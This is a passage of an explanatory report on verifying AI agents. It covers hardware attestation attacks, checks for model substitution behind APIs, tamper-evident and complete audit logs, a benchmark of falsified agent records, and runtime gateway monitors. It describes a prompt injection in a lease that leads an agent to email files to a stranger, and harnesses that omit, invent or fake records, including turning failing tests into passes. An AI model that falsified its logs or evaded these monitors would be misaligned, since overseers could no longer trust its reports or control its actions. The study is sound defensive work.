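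The attacker then starts a virtual machine running any software and overwrites its launch measurement with that of a legitimate machine. When a verifier asks for evidence, the hardware signs the false measurement with its genuine key. This forgery works even in TDX's stronger integrity mode. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), reading other customers' memory worked only in the default mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

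### The vendors' replies, and who holds the machine

The manufacturers do not dispute these results. Intel's announcement on the 2025 attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plan for mitigations, for the same reason. SC Media reports that both companies took this position again on DDRop. A quick fix is unlikely in any case, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in current processors.

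*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains that customers need not trust a cloud company as the operator of the software beneath their virtual machines, but must trust it not to attack the running hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that customers buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list rogue technicians, tampering during shipment and orders from law enforcement as ways to get the brief physical access that DDRop needs.

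The strength of the evidence about an agent depends heavily on where the machine is. If the firm rents the machine from a large cloud company, the evidence is fairly strong, because the firm's staff can't reach the memory modules and an attacker needs an accomplice in a guarded data centre. If the firm runs the agent in its own server room, it controls the machine that produces the evidence, and the manufacturers offer the mail service no protection against the firm itself. The service would do better to treat such evidence as the firm's signed statement about its own software.

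A verifier can reduce the risk by accepting evidence only from machines whose location it can confirm, or only from individual processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects began building both checks after TEE.fail. A verifier that relies on a list has to trust whoever compiled it, as well as the chip.

Other faults can be exploited with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which extracts the root secret behind the keys that sign their attestation reports. AMD ties those keys to firmware versions so that a patched machine can prove it is patched, and anyone with the root secret can undermine that proof.

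A client can also send data to the wrong machine after attestation succeeds. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to a TLS connection. An attacker can relay evidence from a genuine server while the client encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp, among others. If the firm attested a remote server and then sent the lease to a model there, the text could reach a different machine.

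### When the model is behind an API

If the firm rents its model from a provider through an API, an interface for programs, the harness only sends a prompt and gets text back. Even perfect evidence about the harness then doesn't show which model wrote the answer, so the firm has to take the provider's word for it.

The provider has an incentive to substitute a smaller or heavily quantized model, because it costs less to run. It could also change the model for good reasons without telling anyone. Either change may make the document agent worse at choosing between two drafts of the lease, or more likely to follow a hidden instruction. The firm's tests of the original model would no longer apply.

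Under Sharif's draft, the provider would sign every answer. The signature would cover a hash of the text, the model's name and version, a hash of its weights, the time, a nonce and, optionally, a hash of the prompt. But a provider can put the expensive model's hash on the cheap model's answer, and the signature will still verify. A further signed record, which includes evidence from the hardware, is meant to prevent this by tying the signing key to one deployment of one model. How far that evidence can be trusted depends on who holds the machine, which here is the provider.

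Researchers have therefore looked for checks that rely less on the provider's statements. Some need only the text of its answers. Others require the provider to send extra data, give the checker its random numbers or produce a mathematical proof.

### Comparing answers statistically

If the weights are public, the firm can run its own copy and compare the two sets of answers. A single answer proves little because a model's output is normally partly random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples came from the same distribution.

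The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference copy, several times each. A function k scores how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. Let x and x′ be answers from the API, and y and y′ answers from the reference copy. The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

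where E means the average over pairs. If both piles come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the piles as within them, and D is close to zero. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester shuffles the labels "API" and "reference" many times and recomputes D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the tester reports a difference.

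In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false alarm rate, one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would fail by chance, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain 11 failures. Quantization, a watermark, a different setting or a software fault could each have changed the answers, so the failures are not necessarily cases of cheating.

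A provider that wants to evade the test can use the real model for some requests only. Suppose it substitutes a cheaper model in a random share q of cases. The statistic then shrinks to

D(mixture) = q² × D(full substitution)

At q = 0.1 the signal is a hundredth of its former size, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. A provider could also recognise testers by their repeated prompts and reserve the real model for them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined quantization, random substitution and evasion of benchmark questions, and found that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting subtle or adaptive cheating. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to each word worked better, but many APIs do not return them.

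A firm that uses a closed model has no reference copy of it. The firm can detect a change by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but it can't detect a substitution this way if the provider has served the substitute since the first day.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A model computes large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces each answer. These differ much more between models than the final text does. In two methods, the provider returns some of this information with the text.

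In TOPLOC, introduced by Ong and colleagues in 2025, the provider compresses the largest activations from the model's last layer into a short code and sends it with the answer. The checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small numerical differences. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the model can process a finished text all at once, whereas it has to write one token (a fragment of text about as long as a short word) at a time.

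TOPLOC can detect a changed prompt as well as a changed model, which is useful if the provider might add instructions of its own. It is weaker at showing which model wrote the answer. A provider could have a cheap model write the text, then run that text once through the expensive model to get the right activations. The checker does the same with its own copy of the expensive model, so the codes would match. The provider would save less money, though, and the checker could look for words that the expensive model would have been very unlikely to choose.

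With SVIP, which Sun, Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, the firm does not have to run the model. A trusted party trains a small program to recognise the activations of one specific model, using a secret that the provider does not know. The provider sends its activations in processed form, and the firm checks them with the small program. A provider that collects many accepted responses could try to train an adapter that makes a cheaper model's activations pass the check, so the trusted party has to change the secret from time to time.

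Both methods need the provider's cooperation. TOPLOC also requires the checker to have the model's weights, so most firms that use closed models can't use it unless an auditor with access to the weights does the checking.

### Why running it again gives a different answer

The most direct check would be to run the same prompt through the same model and compare the answers word for word. This works well for ordinary software, but two problems complicate it for language models.

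One source of variation in a model's output is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. If "attached" has a probability of 0.6 and "enclosed" 0.4, a random number of 0.55 selects "attached" and 0.7 selects "enclosed". The checker can reproduce the draw if the provider shares the seed, the starting value from which the software generates its random numbers. The provider should not be free to choose the seed, because it could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked.

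The other comes from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can alter the result. With four digits,

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001

because the computer rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 at each step in the first line, but rounds 1000.8 up in the second. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the software may split its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the service was. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides between them, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

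The AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed how common this is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large open model with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. The company then rewrote the arithmetic so that the numbers in each sum are added in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched.

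That fix slows the model down. In the company's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. Later in September 2025, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, reported an average slowdown of about 34%. A provider might accept this for a bank's audited transactions but has little reason to accept it for all its traffic. Even with the fix, a checker using different processors may get different roundings.

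*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does not require exact agreement. The checker runs the provider's answer through a reference copy of the model with the same seed, and measures how far each token is from the one the reference copy would have chosen. Rounding occasionally changes the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores, but a quantized or substituted model produces larger and more frequent differences. The provider's only extra work is to use an agreed seed. The shared seed also closes much of the gap in TOPLOC, because a cheap model's text would seldom match the tokens the expensive model would have sampled with that seed.

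### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment c, a short value that fixes the weights W without disclosing them. For each prompt x it returns the answer y and a proof that it knows weights W for which

c = Commit(W) and y = f(W, x)

where f is the model's arithmetic. The firm can check the proof without seeing W and without repeating the computation. This makes the method suitable for closed models, and it needs no trusted hardware.

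The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. The provider has to express every multiplication in whole numbers instead of the usual rounded decimals so that the proof system can handle it, and steps that aren't simple sums and products need special treatment. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. An agent calls its model at least twice to send one lease, so proving those calls could delay the email by half an hour. Current leading models are also likely to be much larger than the one tested.

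A dishonest provider cannot feasibly produce a valid proof for the wrong answer, but it can commit to the wrong weights at the outset. For an open model, the publisher or an auditor can confirm that the commitment c matches the published weights. For a closed model, the firm learns only that the same weights answered every prompt, and it needs someone with access to the model to confirm which weights they are.

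| Check | What the checker needs | Reported errors | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | The weights, or answers from a trusted copy | Detected a median of 77.4% of altered models | About 10 answers per prompt |
| SVIP | A small trained program and the provider's activations | Below 5% in each direction | Under 0.01 seconds per check |
| TOPLOC | The weights, suitable hardware and the provider's codes | None in Ong's tests | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and one pass through the model |
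| DiFR, using text alone | The weights, suitable hardware and the seed | Almost perfect detection of 4-bit copies after 300 tokens | One pass through the model |
| zkLLM | A commitment that somebody has tied to the right weights | Negligible if the cryptography holds | Up to 15 minutes for each inference |

These error rates come from substitutions the researchers chose, and a provider that knows the method would choose others. For a firm with an open model and a modest budget, running DiFR on a random sample of requests looks like the best value. The provider can't tell in advance which answers the firm will check, so even rare checks make regular substitution risky. With a closed model, the practical options are hardware evidence and the contract.

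### An attested model reads the lease

Zhou's paper uses the term "behavioral verifiability" for evidence that an answer is the authentic output of a stated model. The term is easy to misread, because such evidence shows which computation produced the answer but not whether anyone wanted that answer. The primer on *AMD SEV-SNP* makes the same distinction for ordinary programs: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

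Suppose the firm uses every method at once. The harness runs in a TEE in a guarded data centre, and its hash, the standing instructions and the tool list all match the approved versions. The provider serves the right model, shares its seed, returns fingerprints and attaches a proof to each answer. At 10:05 the agent opens the lease containing the landlord's hidden line, and the model still outputs a `send_message` call that would send the whole folder to a stranger's address.

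The launch measurement is the same as at 9:00 because no code has changed. The fingerprints match because the checker's copy receives the same prompt, including the hidden line. The proof confirms that y = f(W, x), where x contains the landlord's instruction and y is the call that carries it out. If the firm replays the request with the same seed, its own copy of the model will also produce the stranger's address.

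## Audit logs: unchanged records and missing records

If the agent sends the folder to a stranger, the firm will produce the agent's log when people ask what it sent and on whose authority. The log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if it has an entry for every event in its scope. Cryptography can provide strong evidence of integrity, but it is little help with completeness, because there is nothing to hash or sign if the harness never wrote an entry.

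### Building a tamper-evident log

On a day when the agent acts eight times, the harness writes entries e₁ to e₈, and e₆ records the email with the lease. The simplest protection is a signature on each entry. An intruder without the harness's key can't change the recipient in e₆ without invalidating the signature, but can delete the entry and its signature, and the other seven will still verify.

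A hash chain exposes the deletion. The harness starts from a fixed value c₀, computes

c₁ = H(c₀, e₁)

c₂ = H(c₁, e₂)

and continues to c₈, signing each result. Every value depends on all the entries before it, so if e₆ is missing, the recomputed chain will not match the signed values for the entries that follow. But an intruder can still cut the log off after e₅, since the first five entries form a valid chain by themselves. The firm can do more, because it has the key. It can remove e₆, recompute the rest of the chain and sign it again.

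The firm can give up this power by regularly sending the newest value, called a checkpoint, to another party, such as its auditor or a public timestamping service. Once the auditor holds c₈, any rewritten version of those eight entries will produce a different value. The protection starts only when the auditor receives the checkpoint, so with one checkpoint a day at 18:00, the firm has almost eight hours to rewrite an entry from 10:05. A dishonest firm could also keep two versions of the log and send a checkpoint from each to a different auditor. The auditors would notice only if they compared checkpoints.

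To check a single entry in a chain, an auditor may have to process many others, including emails that are none of the auditor's business. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂), and so on to h₈

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The checkpoint is now the signed root. To prove that the lease email is in the log, the firm supplies e₆ and three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The auditor then works upwards:

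1. Compute h₆ = H(e₆).
2. Compute h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆).
3. Compute h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈).
4. Compute H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

This is an inclusion proof. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, and the auditor never sees the other entries. The auditor can also easily use the tree to check that today's log extends yesterday's. If the auditor received h₁₂₃₄ as yesterday's checkpoint, the firm supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor checks that the two hash to today's root.

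| Protection | Intruder edits an entry | Intruder deletes an entry from the middle | Firm later rewrites the log | Harness never wrote the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on each entry | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Signed hash chain | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Chain or tree with an outside checkpoint | Detected | Detected | Detected, for entries before the checkpoint | Missed |

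### What an entry contains

AIMS requires deployments to keep durable, tamper-evident audit logs. Kasselman and colleagues list seven items that the logs must cover at a minimum. For the lease email, they might be:

| Required item | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://firm.example/agents/document` |
| Person or system the agent acts for | The employee |
| Resource or tool | The mail service |
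| Action requested and authorization decision | `send_message`, allowed |
| Time and an identifier linking related records | 10:05, request 4471 |
| Posture or risk state that influenced the decision | Harness matched its approved hash |
| Remediation or revocation, and its cause | None |

The entry omits both counsel's address and the lease. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the AIMS minimum covers the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, whereas OWASP, in its list of security risks for agents, asks firms to log them. If the agent sent the folder to a stranger a minute later, the new entry could differ only in the time and the request number. A log could therefore meet the AIMS minimum without recording who received the folder.

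*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an individually submitted Internet-Draft, proposes a record format that holds much more. It defines five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A tool-call entry must include the arguments, so it would show the address the agent used. But the timestamp and the identifier that links a call to its result are optional, so a record could follow the format without showing when the email went out or whether the mail service accepted it. The reasoning entries are also of uncertain value to an auditor, because some model providers encrypt this text and an agent's visible reasoning may differ from whatever produced the action.

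The format has no official standing yet. Birkholz and colleagues told the IETF that it had no cross-vendor standard for such records, and they published a revised draft on 31 August 2026. Slides for the IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* propose an extension that would carry the records inside vCon, a container format for recorded conversations.

The harness or a separate recording tool signs the finished record. The signature does not cover a summary header that repeats the session's start and end times, so a verifier should read the times from the record itself. Even those times are only the signer's claim. Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can detect changes made before signing, and that an agent that controls its own recording "can omit or falsify entries".

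The signed record can also carry receipts from a transparency service. The firm submits the record to the service, which adds it to a public or shared log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. The receipt is good evidence that the record existed in this form when the service registered it. It doesn't show that the record is accurate, because a record describing an email that the agent never sent would get an equally valid receipt.

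*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another Internet-Draft, therefore proposes that each participant keep its own records. The user's software would record prompts and approvals, the agent its actions and delegations, and the mail service each request as it arrived. A shared identifier would link these records. The mail service would then be a second writer, a party outside the agent's control that also records the agent's actions.

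### The EU AI Act and its logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify situations that may create a risk. Birkholz and colleagues note that Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. The Act specifies in detail what to log only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who checked the results.

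A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. An agent that emails leases probably falls into neither group, but one that ranks job applicants would fall under Annex III.

Article 14, on human oversight, applies on the same dates and requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A log of the employee's clicks on "Send" is not evidence that the employee could do either.

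Two standards are meant to fill in the technical detail. As of September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft ballot stage since 28 August, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was under approval. Zhao couldn't obtain either text, so it is unclear how far the standards will specify the evidence for particular claims. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email", or who should write them.

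### Turning a statement into a claim that someone can check

Zhao borrows a method from financial auditing, in which an auditor settles the criteria and the available evidence before accepting a job. A claim about an agent is auditable if four things are fixed before anyone reads a record:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them;
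- the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" fails this test immediately. Zhao applies the method to six more specific claims that firms commonly make:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Run records that match the documented versions of the model, tool definitions and controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
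| Every external action is logged | A match in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved grant covering each action and its arguments | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy in force, tested against the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as a ban on identifying information |
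| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by another party, and a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excess permissions | Results for each data source, compared with a trivial method | Whether the agent will do as well in a new deployment |

Zhao then works through the approval claim for a document agent similar to the one in the running example. The firm's policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and can approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. The auditable claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7.

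This claim is narrower than the firm's original statement that a person approves every external email. If the agent pasted the lease into the body of an email, the claim would not cover it because the email would have no attachment.

The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish at least one violation. It is "supported" if they establish that the auditor has every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

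### Two histories with the same log

Zhao uses a simple model to prove when "supported" is impossible. In this model, the audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes and may sign its own log. It may leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the firm's mail gateway and authorization server, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records.

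A world w is one possible history of March together with its records, R(w). The auditor's rule V returns a verdict based only on those records. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only where it is false.

Now take two worlds with the same records, where the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂:

R(w₁) = R(w₂)

It follows that V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)), because the record is the rule's only input. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both, which is Zhao's lemma.

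For example, the agent sends emails a and b in w₁, both with valid grants. In w₂ it also sends email c without a grant, and the harness doesn't record c. The agent's log contains a and b in both worlds, with the same hashes and signatures. An auditor who has only this log cannot tell the worlds apart, however carefully they check the hashes and signatures.

Three corollaries follow:

- *Coverage.* If the agent could always have sent one more forbidden email without changing the independent records, no sound rule can return "supported". To prove this, take any world where the claim is true and add such an email, which the harness omits. The claim is now false but the records are the same, so the lemma applies.
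- *Authorization.* If the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, and the independent records do not show such an approval for some email, no sound rule can return "supported". There is another world with the same records in which nobody approved that email. An approval that appears only in the agent's own log does not help.
- *Completeness.* Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's entries do not change the coverage result. An omitted email was never among those entries, so the signatures and the checkpoint verify in both worlds.

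These corollaries state what an auditor needs in order to support a claim, and meeting them may not be enough.

Showing that the claim is false requires much less evidence. If the records show one email within the claim's scope, and a complete log from the authorization server has no grant for it, the claim must be false. Valid grants for other emails would not change this, because the claim was about every email. A thousand compliant entries written by the harness could not support the claim, because the agent might have sent another email that the harness did not record.

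### One claim under five sets of records

In Zhao's worked case, the auditor tries to combine three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, with no run records | March claim undecidable |
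| B | Three logs that agree about email tx-19 | This email complied |
| C | A delivery and a click for tx-23, but no grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email, tx-31, with no grant reference, and a gap in the server's log | This email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable |

In State A, the auditor sees that the firm configured an approval step and that the email tool accepts any recipient. This shows what the agent could do in March. The configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't tell what the agent did.

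State B is an example of good evidence because its three records match. At 10:02:11 the server recorded that a named user had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment hash. Three seconds later the agent's log recorded the email with a reference to the grant. At 10:02:15 the gateway recorded the delivery, with a hash it had computed itself. The auditor would have to check every other delivery in March the same way before supporting the claim.

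In State C, the agent sent an attachment to `press@example.net` after someone clicked to confirm in its chat window. The click is not a grant, for the reasons AIMS gives, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the email. If that log is complete, the March claim is false. This finding concerns only the policy, because the employee may well have wanted the press to have the document.

State D looks similar, but the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. The missing hour may have included a grant, so the auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

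State E shows that verifying a log's integrity doesn't establish that it is complete. The agent's log passes verification, but the gateway shows a fourth email from the same account. The harness may have failed to record it, the agent may have sent it by another route, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't tell which, because the gateway recorded which account sent the email but not which program. If the gateway required the signed requests described earlier, it could record which key had signed each email, and the auditor could normally tell which explanation was right.

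### How independent the second writer is

The method depends on Zhao's assumptions about the independent writers, and the hardest to satisfy is that the agent cannot bypass them. A gateway log covers the claim only if every external email has to pass through that gateway. An agent with a web browser could send email through another mail service without the gateway recording it. The coverage corollary would then apply again, despite the second writer. The firm therefore has to block every other route out of the agent's environment and show that the block was in place throughout March.

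A writer may also be independent for one verifier but not for another. In Zhao's case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the grant log. This separation is reasonable for an internal auditor checking the team that runs the agent. It is not enough for outside counsel or a regulator, because all three logs come from the firm, and its managers could order changes to every one of them. The running example is stronger because another company runs the mail service. Even so, Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not deal with a service that refuses to record events, or with operators who collude across all the roles.

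The third assumption is that if no grant is recorded, none was issued. The contradiction in State C therefore holds only if the authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period, and State D shows how easily a log can lose an hour of records. Numbering the grants in sequence would expose many such gaps if the server is honest.

Zhao also assumes that the audited party never records an action that didn't happen. Real harnesses can do this, but the three corollaries would hold even without the assumption. They require only two possible worlds with the same records, and weakening the assumption makes more worlds possible. Contradictions would be somewhat harder to establish without the assumption. In State C, for example, the agent's own log entry would no longer prove that it sent the email. In practice, though, a firm has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent.

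For these reasons, the proofs are more useful for identifying weak evidence than for producing strong evidence. If a vendor claims to have "tamper-proof logs", a buyer can ask which record the agent does not write. Zhao has not tested how well auditors would apply the method.

### Records from real agents

The lemma shows that self-written records can hide an omission, but not how often real agents' records do so or whether a careful reader would notice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates both questions. The benchmark takes its name from the courtroom rule because a record written only by the harness is the harness's own account of what it did.

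They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to cite a line of code for each one. A model from another vendor also found no framework that kept an independently checkable record. Human annotators did not check this particular finding.

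Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check, correctly, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

Some records were misleading even though no one had altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model's reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects it and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, SWE-agent left out rejected replies in 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with an outside record, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

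Readers still found the records useful. Three language models could identify the fault that the agent had worked on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. But they were much worse at noticing that someone had tampered with a record. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records, removing, rewriting or adding a single item, and asked whether anyone had altered it:

| Reader | Altered records identified | Clean records wrongly called altered |
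|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive than it looks because the model also called two in five clean records altered. The models also overestimated their evidence, claiming that something beyond the agent's own words supported their answers 18 to 55 percentage points more often than it did.

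Newer models may catch more rewrites and clumsy additions, but a more capable model has no extra evidence of a clean omission if the remaining text is equally consistent with an honest run. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek on aider records, including 14 with a missing reply. Claude called 7 of those 14 unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of record apart.

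### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues put a recorder at each of those points. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. A separate process kept the combined ledger out of the harness's reach. They also linked the ledger's rows in a hash chain and had a public service timestamp the latest row.

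Let L be the set of items in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record. The comparison looks for

items in L but not in R, which the harness omitted

items in R but not in L, which the harness invented or rewrote

An automatic check needs a short set of rules to split each record format into items and to exempt text that the harness legitimately writes itself. In the fairest test, Dai and colleagues fixed these rules before running three harnesses with a model that they had not used before:

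| Change to the record | Reported |
|---|---|
| Added item | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten item | 16 of 17 |
| Removed item | 29 of 30 |
| All changes | 64 of 66 |

The check raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in those runs. On an earlier set of records, the check found 109 of 115 changes, but the researchers had written part of the exemption list after reading those records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, it would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, so the rules need careful preparation for each format.

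The researchers also had a model that knew the rules try to add false items that the check would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A stricter version, which let each ledger item match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness.

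A harness could also give the model and the ledger the same false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger, so the log of model traffic contained the false result too. In the 11 runs where a test had failed, the other half of the ledger exposed the change because it had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure.

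These experiments also applied Zhao's conditions. In the runs with fixed rules, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging proxy, and no attempted outside connection succeeded. The operator still controlled the ledger, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This is stronger evidence than a checkpoint because the provider wrote its copies independently of the operator.

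The results come from five coding agents, 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each and one operator, so they don't establish how the method would perform on agents that run for days. The check also can't detect a change to the text of a run's last tool output, because that output never returns to the model. For the document agent, a log of programs and files would be particularly weak evidence, because the important event is a network request to the mail service. The firm would have to send that request through a recorder too, or compare the agent's log with the mail service's.

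### The privacy cost of a second record

A ledger of model traffic contains everything the model reads. For the document agent, that includes the employee's request, the whole lease and any other file it opened. Dai and colleagues found that the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, so the firm would be keeping a second copy of its confidential documents that could be stolen. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts may also contain passwords, and that a model's reasoning may include guesses about a person's health or politics.

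Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. To test policy P-7, the mail gateway could record the time, the sending program, the recipient, the attachment's hash and an identifier that links the email to other records. That would be enough to detect an email to a stranger without storing the lease. The record wouldn't show why the agent chose that address, which investigators would want to know after an injection. A firm could keep the full model traffic for a few weeks and the short gateway record for much longer.

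Hashing doesn't make a record anonymous. Anyone who has a copy of the lease can hash it and find out whether the agent sent that file. Email addresses are even easier to recover, because an attacker can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the firm stores the value separately. It also lets the firm delete the document and the random value while the hash stays in the append-only log. The chain still verifies, but nobody can feasibly connect the entry to the document.

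Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a hash in a transparency log reveals that an interaction took place at a particular time, even when its contents stay secret. The identifier that links records across services also lets those services track an agent, and often the person behind it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Either would let the auditor match the agent's log with the mail service's, while making it harder for the mail service and the translation company to combine their records about the employee.

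## Checking actions against rules as they happen

Even a complete log describes an email only after somebody has received it. A runtime monitor checks each action the agent proposes against a rule before the action takes place. The firm can run the monitor in a gateway, a program that every tool call has to pass through on its way from the harness to outside services.

### One rule and three emails

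For each call, the gateway receives the tool's name, the arguments and a history of what the agent has done so far in the job. It evaluates the rule and then allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person. A rule for the document agent might look like this:

```
before send_message(recipient, attachments):
    if recipient is not counsel's address:
        block
    if any attachment did not come from the lease folder:
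        block
    if this job has already sent an attachment:
        ask the employee
    otherwise:
        allow
```

Suppose the agent proposes three emails during one job:

| Proposed email | Sent earlier in the job | Test that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lease, to counsel | Nothing | None | The gateway allows it |
| The whole folder, to a stranger | The lease | Recipient | The gateway blocks it |
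| A memo about replacing counsel, to counsel | The lease | Earlier attachment | The gateway asks the employee |

The rule stops the second email even if no one finds the hidden line in the lease. The test compares two addresses, so it gives the same result whatever is in the model's input. The third result is partly luck, because if the agent had sent the memo first, the gateway would have allowed it and then prompted the employee about the lease.

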